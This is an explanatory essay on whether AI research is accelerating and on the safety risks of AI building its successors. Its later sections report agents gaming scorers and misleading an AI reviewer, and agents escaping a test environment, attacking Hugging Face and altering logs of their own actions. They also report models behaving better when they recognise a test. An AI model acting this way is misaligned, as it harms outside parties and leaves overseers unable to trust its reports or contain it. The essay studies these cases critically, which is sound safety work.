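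METR's finding about compute doesn't fully answer this, because a lab's total compute can grow steadily while the lab spends an unusually large share of it on one model. The index will then jump when that model arrives. But removing the whole gain from the larger run could overcorrect, because earlier models also benefited from growing training runs. A fair comparison would remove only the gain from the unusual part of the increase.

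If Mythos was only a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. The newsletter thezvi argues that the public models are consistent with this, but that the three unreleased internal models rule it out. The internal models do make a single jump less likely, but saying they rule it out seems too strong, because there are only three, they finished training within about four months, and the confidence intervals are wide.

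Ord's 1.4 may be compatible with METR's 2, because his figure is an average over the period since October 2025, while METR was estimating the pace at the end of it. If, apart from the jump, Anthropic's pace rose steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 1.8 a year later, the average would be 1.4 and the final pace would be well within METR's range. This would also fit METR's view that AI's contribution grew during the year.

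Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, instead points out that the index scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a good reason not to treat an objection to the scores as a refutation of METR. But the scores are most of what outsiders can examine, so Ord's objection still weakens the case they can check for themselves.

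### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. A lab that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already shown to work, without any unusual help from AI.

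People had the same argument about Mythos in April. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, so the field overall hadn't accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, disputed whether this analysis was meaningful. thezvi thought it was, but preferred to compare Claude with earlier Claude models, which had particular weaknesses on the index. If those weaknesses no longer lower a new model's score, that is a real change in what to expect from the next one.

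Comparing Anthropic with its rivals also hides any acceleration they share. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too. If AI had made Anthropic's progress 2 times as fast and its rivals' progress 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would have sped up by only a third relative to them (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). A small relative gain is therefore good evidence against an advantage unique to Anthropic, but much weaker evidence against AI having sped up progress across companies.

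The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. His initial scepticism makes his check more persuasive than one by someone who already agreed. But public data can show only whether progress became faster, so his check has little bearing on the 80 per cent.

### What Anthropic said before the review

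Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates for months, and they stayed below a doubling.

| Source | Anthropic's progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Faster "by less than a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast |
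| METR's review, November 2026 | 1.9 times as fast on the index, and about 2 overall |

Infobae reports that METR got the higher figure, 1.9 rather than 1.7, by including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders measure progress from the models they can use, so they tend to notice a change of pace later than the lab does.

The August statement is harder to defend. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, which fits the statement's "less than a factor of 2". But the data were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the phrase would have been equally true of 1.1. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August report, which covered events up to 15 July, and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. Whether the figure was above or below 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a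 threshold at two years of progress in one year, which the company has since said it has crossed.

The estimates also can't show whether the acceleration is increasing. The private figure for August was slightly higher than METR's index figure for October, and each estimate used a different set of models.

### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI's public index shows the best score rising at a steady rate since 2024. This does not necessarily contradict METR's result, because the index follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included its unreleased models. One lab can accelerate for some time without changing the best score.

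| | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which gains 15 points a year | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Company B, which doubles its pace from 10 to 20 points a year | 145 | 165 | 185 |
| Best score | 150 | 165 | 185 |

In the first year the best score rises by 15 points, as it would have without Company B. It rises faster only in the second year, when B takes the lead. So if Anthropic keeps its new pace, stays ahead and releases its models, the public index should start to rise faster. If the index doesn't, the explanation that Anthropic was catching up will look much more plausible.

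Before METR's review, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* took a similar position. Todd thought the evidence might show the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell.

### Benchmarks and real research work

Naam's more recent argument uses data on how people use AI inside companies. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by both an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results and AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

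This is a strong objection to applying benchmark trends directly to real work. It doesn't contradict METR's review, because Naam compares OpenAI's progress with forecasts, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier pace. A lab can double its pace and still fall far short of a forecast that its pace would quadruple. As with OpenAI's success rates, a shift towards harder tasks may also be hiding some of the improvement.

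OpenAI's counts of agents' running time and of experiments measure the amount of research more directly than the resulting progress. Even if agents alone caused the rise in experiments, the company's models would improve in proportion only if the additional experiments were as informative as the earlier ones. They may not be, because a researcher who can run ten experiments instead of two will probably start with the two most promising.

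Naam and METR differ in emphasis on how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier ones. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and says it is less certain about broader work. That uncertainty also applies to the role AI can play in future progress, because deciding what to research and which results to trust is among the least well-specified work in a lab.

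## Under what conditions would the improvement sustain itself?

AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each gain in AI's research ability led to a larger one, without any increase in the number of researchers or chips. Several groups worked out versions of this condition in 2026. They largely agree on what it requires, but labs have published few of the numbers needed to tell whether it holds.

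Self-sustaining improvement requires more than AI speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show that Anthropic meets this requirement, because the company was also using more compute every year.

### How much further gain one gain produces

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the number of people each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. It measures how much further improvement a gain in research ability produces in the next development cycle.

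Suppose a lab makes its AI 10 per cent better at research, and measure every later gain against the same starting level.

| Round | Gain if the reproduction number is 0.8 | Gain if it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 23.6% |
| Total after 10 rounds | 45% | 159% |
| Eventual total | 50% | No limit |

At 0.8, the gains add up to 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 per cent and then effectively stop. At 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. In Burtsev's equations, gains follow this pattern closely only when a lab does a lot of research in each cycle. Otherwise they grow or fade more slowly.

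Burtsev calculates the number from three quantities:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / rise in difficulty

Suppose that making AI 1 per cent better at research could make further research 2 per cent more productive. Failed tests and slow reviews waste 40 per cent of that gain, leaving 1.2 per cent. The same advance uses up some of the easier ideas, making further progress 1.5 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. If a lab cut the waste to 17.5 per cent, the number would rise to 1.1. The lab could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by fixing its review process, without a more capable model.

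In the simplest version of the model, hiring people or buying chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. A lab can therefore advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or have one above 1 before any acceleration is visible. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

Labs also learn from each other. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gain at one also produces 0.3 of a gain at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, although neither could sustain the process alone. Data from a single lab might therefore not show that the process can sustain itself.

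A reproduction number above 1 may not last. Burtsev expects ideas within a single approach to building AI to become so hard to find that the number falls below 1 again. A new approach could then start another period of acceleration.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Economists have a standard model of how research produces progress, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

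growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × R^k

*A* is AI capability, which most versions of the model measure by how efficiently the software uses a given set of chips. *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate unless effort rises. The exponent *k* measures the returns to effort. If *k* is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate.

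While people do the research, a lab has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. Now suppose that AI does all of it and that research effort rises in proportion to capability, so R = mA, where *m* is another constant. Substituting this gives:

growth rate of A = c × m^k × A^(k − b)

Growth accelerates if *k* is greater than *b*. With *k* at 1.4 and *b* at 1, each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 32 per cent. With *k* at 0.7 and *b* still at 1, each doubling lowers it by 19 per cent. The ratio *k*/*b* equals Burtsev's reproduction number for a lab where AI does all the research and no gains are wasted.

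Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this condition to assess whether years of progress could happen in months. The paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They rely on estimates of k/b that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values at which progress would slow.

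Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get a *k* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the next doublings would take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, that *k*/*b* stays the same, and that no other bottleneck appears.

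If the series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail at some point, though not necessarily before progress is ten times as fast.

A *k* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that economists usually assume *k* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the ratio is right but *k* is 1, *b* is 0.72 and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17. The ratio matters much more, because at 0.73, the bottom of one of the ranges, progress would slow with each doubling.

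The estimates also have weaknesses that affect the ratio itself. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields. Compute was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips. Correcting for the growth in compute would lower the ratio. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, and including these could raise it.

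The assumption that effort rises in proportion to capability is reasonable when *A* measures the efficiency of running a model. If the same chips can run twice as many copies, the lab has twice as many AI researchers. The assumption is less reasonable when *A* measures training efficiency, because a better-trained model isn't equivalent to more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues point out that one brilliant researcher may do what any number of mediocre ones can't. If so, the assumption would understate the effect of more capable models.

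Their calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump in effort when AI takes over. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (with a range of 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. Even if *k* were below *b*, so that the acceleration didn't sustain itself, such a jump could speed up progress a lot for a while. Suppose *k* is 0.5, *b* is 1, and research effort suddenly rises 100-fold. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast and then slows, but *A* still rises 100-fold in about a year, compared with two and a half years at today's pace.

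### If AI researchers still need chips for experiments

So far the model treats research effort as a single quantity, but a lab also needs compute for experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. AI researchers would substitute for experimental compute if careful reasoning let them learn as much from fewer or smaller tests. They would complement it if every promising idea still needed a large test, however well they had thought it through.

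Suppose a lab gets 100 times as much AI labour but no more chips for experiments. In a common economic model that gives both inputs equal weight, total research effort rises by these amounts:

| Relationship between AI labour and compute | Elasticity of substitution | Total research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 2 | 30 |
| Borderline | 1 | 10 |
| Complements | 0.5 | 2 |
| Strong complements | 0.25 | 1.3 |

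If AI labour and compute are complements, adding more AI labour eventually contributes almost nothing, and acceleration stops until the lab gets more chips. In the borderline case, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41 per cent, so acceleration requires half of *k* to exceed *b*. On the average estimates Chan and colleagues use, half of *k* is 0.70 and *b* is 1.01, so growth would slow. Halving *k* may be too pessimistic if those estimates already describe the effect of labour alone, but they come from years when labour and compute were growing together.

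In a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relationship between researchers and compute by comparing how labs' use of each changed with their relative prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls their findings inconclusive. An economist at METR led that later paper, and Whitfill and Wu both contributed to it.

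Self-sustaining improvement depends largely on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. For example, if a useful test takes 1 per cent of the compute of the largest run, a lab that uses as much compute for tests as for that run can do 100 tests. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because the lab will also use them to get more out of the largest run, and a useful test will still take 1 per cent of that run's compute.

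There is evidence that some ideas need large tests. The Transformer brings large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. A 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better pre-training methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5 at small scale. Labs' use of compute also suggests that they consider experiments important. By one estimate, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

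However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small runs, and better prediction methods could make AI labour a better substitute for compute. Large-scale methods may also dominate mainly because labs have had ever more compute and little reason to look for alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't settle it. If it is true, a lab with fixed compute might make more progress than history suggests.

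A different reply is that AI could help supply the missing chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed in a 2026 economic model that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could cause an explosion, even if some tasks were not automated. AI companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy compute. This route depends on physical construction and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

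Without more compute, software would have to improve much faster to maintain the present pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold for the same money and spending on it grows 2.5-fold. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this multiplies effective compute about 11-fold a year. To match that with a fixed set of chips, algorithms would have to double in efficiency 2.2 times as often as they do now.

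A lab could best settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling researchers alone brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, compute would seem to limit progress only weakly.

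Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for physical experiments.

### How long each round takes

Ord argues that too little attention has gone to the generation time, which is the time an improvement takes to help produce the next one. An agent can redesign its harness in seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips would take decades. The fastest loops tend to run out of improvements early if the model doesn't change, since a harness can improve a given model's performance only so far.

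In the growth model, capability could reach infinity within a finite time because each improvement takes effect immediately. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, has a lower limit, however large each improvement is. If *A* rises by the same proportion in each round, progress speeds up as the rounds get shorter, then settles into fast exponential growth once they reach their minimum length. Progress slows later as the technology approaches its limits.

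Ord also warns against reading too much into a few months of rising growth rates. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, that would be spectacular, but even if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date.

The largest training runs currently take three months or more. If each new model took three months and doubled *A*, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as today, when *A* doubles every 4.5 months. For progress to be ten times as fast as today, each three-month round would have to produce a model about 100 times as efficient as the last. A lab could avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by making training itself faster, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either can go.

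If training gets faster, testing may take up a larger share of each round of improvement. Two weeks of tests add little to a three-month training run, but they double the length of the round if training takes only two weeks. New chips take longer still because they depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

Delays also affect how soon anyone would notice self-sustaining growth. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and six-month rounds, the gain per round takes at least 3.6 years to double, so growth could look like ordinary progress for a long time. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A steady fall in these times would make continued acceleration more plausible, and a fixed minimum would rule out its most extreme forms.

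### Are the feedback loops strong enough now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough estimate that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues agree, and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so in the long run doubling effort doubles efficiency. For the improvement to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which requires about 15 per cent more R&D productivity per point.

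To see what labs have achieved so far, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of this period and, by the end, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That is a rise of about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise over the same 16 points.

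The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Staff may have overestimated their uplift, and that uplift applies only to people's work. If people's work makes up half of research effort and compute the other half, a fourfold uplift would only double total effort, an increase of about 4 per cent per point.

But the 15 per cent threshold may also be too high. It is calculated from a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year, whereas Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of about sixfold growth a year, and the threshold varies greatly with the growth rate.

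| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | R&D productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 31% |

At sixfold growth, the threshold is about the same as the estimate of what AI has already contributed. A tenfold estimate, which covers all stages of development, would lower the threshold further. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, because it implies each unit of effort achieves less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. The conclusion that the loops are too weak is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but a change in either growth rate could reverse it or make it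 much stronger.

The evidence that the loops are strengthening is more convincing than the evidence for exactly where the threshold lies. Early language models gave researchers little help, so the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 helped AI research much less than the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An average since February 2025 may also hide a larger effect from the most recent points. If the newer model was less than about 7 points ahead of Mythos Preview, the rise from that fourfold uplift to the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's October Slack polls would, taken at face value, pass the 15 per cent threshold. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they show how much a better measure of uplift could change the conclusion.

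Labs could supply most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. A controlled trial that gave some researchers a newer model and others an older one would most directly measure the effect of additional capability.

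Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate only part of AI progress. Rapid gains in one part of the work could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when the slowest remaining part limits overall progress. AI might also get rapidly better at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at messier work. Faster gains in areas where computers can't easily score the answers would be a useful warning sign of a broader acceleration.

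### Forecasts that rest on these models

Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months counts from the point when AI has taken over all the research, so it does not give a calendar date.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, says in the title of its November timelines update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), that an intelligence explosion in 2027 now looks likely after all. That date depends both on when AI can take over the research and on what happens afterwards, so evidence that agents still can't choose research directions would push it back even if the feedback were strong.

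In Burtsev's scenarios, the date when AI reaches a broad human level depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. He sets the model so that the date is 2050 without any feedback. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that always stays below 1, brings it forward to 2047, and the strongest feedback he tries brings it forward to 2030. Burtsev presents these as illustrations, not forecasts, because existing data don't show how strong the feedback is.

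## What are the safety risks of AI systems building their successors?

The main danger is that AI systems could build faults into their successors faster than people can find them. This danger grows if research agents report false results or exceed their authority, and if the people in charge of them understand less of the work and have less time to test each model. There is good evidence that agents cheat and exceed their authority, but much less that faults pass from one model to the next, partly because people still make the main decisions about how to train each model.

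### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A model can write examples for its successor to learn from, score the successor's attempts during reinforcement learning, or write the code that runs the training. If a model sometimes claims to have tested a program when it hasn't, some of the examples it writes will contain the same false claim, and its successor will learn to make it too. If the model also does the scoring, it may reinforce the habit by giving high marks to answers that contain the claim.

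According to Anthropic, today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. As models build their successors, this behaviour could become more frequent and less well understood, until people lose control of the models.

Even a small risk per model adds up. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault that the lab's tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in ten generations is:

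1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, or 18 per cent

This calculation treats the generations as independent, which is doubtful. A lab reuses many of its tests, so if they catch every serious fault in one model, they may well do so in the next. In the extreme case, where the tests either always work or always fail, the chance of missing a serious fault over ten generations stays at 2 per cent, but a lab whose tests fail would have a fault in every model. The risk could also grow, because more capable models can be harder to monitor, as OpenAI acknowledges. If it started at 2 per cent and rose by one percentage point per generation, the total risk over ten generations would be 49 per cent.

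The 18 per cent is the chance that a fault gets through at some point. Later training might remove the fault, or the faulty model might help to build and test its successor, making the fault harder to find.

Some research suggests that training can strengthen a model's existing faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites a finding that consistency training can entrench a tendency to misbehave. This training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a request change. In the paper's own study, AI agents developed safety training for small models, and 74 per cent of the agents' methods used text written by the model being trained.

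The best protection is to check each model before it helps to build another. ReSI, the automated safety loop, checks each update before building on it. Zheng and colleagues limit how much ability the model can lose relative to the original, so small losses can't add up beyond that limit. If each round could lose 1 per cent relative to the previous one, ten rounds could lose almost 10 per cent. If the same limit is relative to the original model, the total loss can't exceed 1 per cent. A lab could apply the same rule to safety, but only for faults that its tests can detect.

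### False research results

Reward hacking does more damage when an AI is scored on research, because a lab that believes a false result may train its next model with a method that doesn't work or drop a safeguard it still needs.

In the weak-to-strong study, the agents found several ways to avoid relying on the weaker model's labels. On maths problems they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems they ran the code to see whether it worked, and they also inferred some of the hidden test answers from changes in their score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

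Running a program is usually an excellent way to check whether it works. It counted as cheating in this study only because Wen and colleagues wanted to imitate a future in which people can't check the answers. If an agent sees only the score, nothing leads it to act in line with that purpose.

Hidden tests, like those in AIDE², catch many false results but not all. In the weak-to-strong study, some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and programming data also did well on the hidden, harder problems, because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

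The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, according to an AI monitor. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve each method before it ran. Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

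A rate of 2.4 per cent is less reassuring in an automated search, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. A search through 150 methods would include three or four cheats on average, and it could select one that succeeded. The monitor was also the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their plans in their reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal theirs.

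In capability research, people should discover false results fairly soon, because a training method that doesn't work won't produce a better model. Safety research has less of this protection, because a method that fails to remove a rare fault may look successful until the circumstances that trigger the fault arise.

### Work that people can't check

People already review less of the code that agents write. The research itself could also become too hard for people to follow. So far it hasn't, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce "alien science", their term for ideas that people find hard to verify.

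AI agents can already produce more research than people can easily review. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The agents therefore had to write a short paper describing each method before they saw its score, and an AI monitor rejected any method whose code didn't match its description. This lets a person study only the winning methods, but they have to trust the monitor about the rest.

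Understanding the finished model is harder still. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's large training runs are essentially experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company's researchers and become harder to interpret as models become more capable.

A lab may be able to rely on a training method that nobody can explain if it tests the resulting model well enough. Doctors have likewise prescribed many drugs before anyone knew how they worked, because trials showed that they were effective. Unlike a drug, however, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to do this.

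### Agents that exceed their authority

During an OpenAI test of its models' ability to solve computer-security problems in July 2026, agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not obtained in the intended way. The agents also altered records of their own actions.

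Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had an impossible task and plenty of time. About 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22 per cent.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

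The attack is especially worrying for RSI because it happened in a research environment, where labs keep their newest models, often with fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. An internal research prototype led the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that do AI research also need access to code, computing clusters and other models, so a lab can't isolate them as thoroughly as it can isolate agents taking a test. In this case, even the test environment failed to contain the agents.

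More than half of the agents on the board joined the attack, so a lab can't count on some of its agents to restrain the others. Anthropic also found that organizations of AI agents can be more effective than individual agents but less aligned (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). The labs that benefit most from large teams of agents may therefore have more misbehaviour to watch for.

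The agents in the incident were apparently trying to pass a test that required them to practise attacks. The incident doesn't show that they wanted power or freedom, and Pachocki points out that they respected one limit, since they didn't try to manipulate people into helping them. But trying to raise a score on a difficult problem gave them enough reason to break the rules, and automated research gives agents scores and difficult problems all the time.

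### Less time to test each model

Faster development leaves less time to find faults in one model before the next is ready. Suppose a fault takes three months to find. If a new model takes six months to build, the lab can correct the fault before it finishes the next one. But three more models may have inherited the fault by then if each takes only a month.

AI can make up some of the lost time by running more tests at once. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a lab has to run about 30,000 tasks. If each takes an hour, a thousand agents can finish in 30 hours. But if the fault appears only after an agent has worked on one project for a week, the test takes at least a week however many agents the lab has.

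A lab can wait for the tests to finish, but it is more likely to do so if its rivals have to wait too. Otherwise, each extra week of testing gives them a chance to catch up.

### Powerful models that only a few companies have

When a lab uses a model internally before releasing it, the public may not learn what AI can do until the model has helped to build its successor. The prototype that led the Hugging Face attack was internal, and METR's review of Anthropic covered three models the company had not released. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

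This could leave governments writing rules for models that labs have already surpassed. Pachocki warns of another risk, an extreme concentration of power if a small group with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts.

Labs may also stay silent about incidents. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that evidence emerged in early September of an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face incident, and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A thorough investigation would need more than transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

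Withholding a model can also protect people. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* recounts that Anthropic said it didn't release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. In the first weeks of a project to secure important systems, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that attackers could also have exploited. Anthropic still announced the model and described what it could do, so a developer can keep a dangerous model off the market without keeping its abilities secret.

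### Automated research can also make models safer

Agents that can improve a model's abilities may also be able to improve its behaviour. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, which could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea in August 2026 on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

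Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that agents couldn't succeed by improving only one. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other would score 30 per cent, less than the 50 per cent for a method that closed half of each. They rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, and didn't let agents train the model to imitate a stronger one.

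The agents mitigated all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their advantage came from luck and much of it probably came from being able to try again. Being able to retry is still a real advantage,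 because an agent's model use costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

In another experiment, which was closer to RSI, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is promising evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5's result was the best of more than 50 attempts to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

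### Is safety as easy to score as capability?

Some safety work is easy to score, as the ten failures show, but Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well. Agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and these failures may matter most in a more capable model.

Good behaviour is also harder to verify than ability. When a model fails to repair a program, the failure is visible because the program is still broken, but a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to be watching may get the same score as one that always behaves well.

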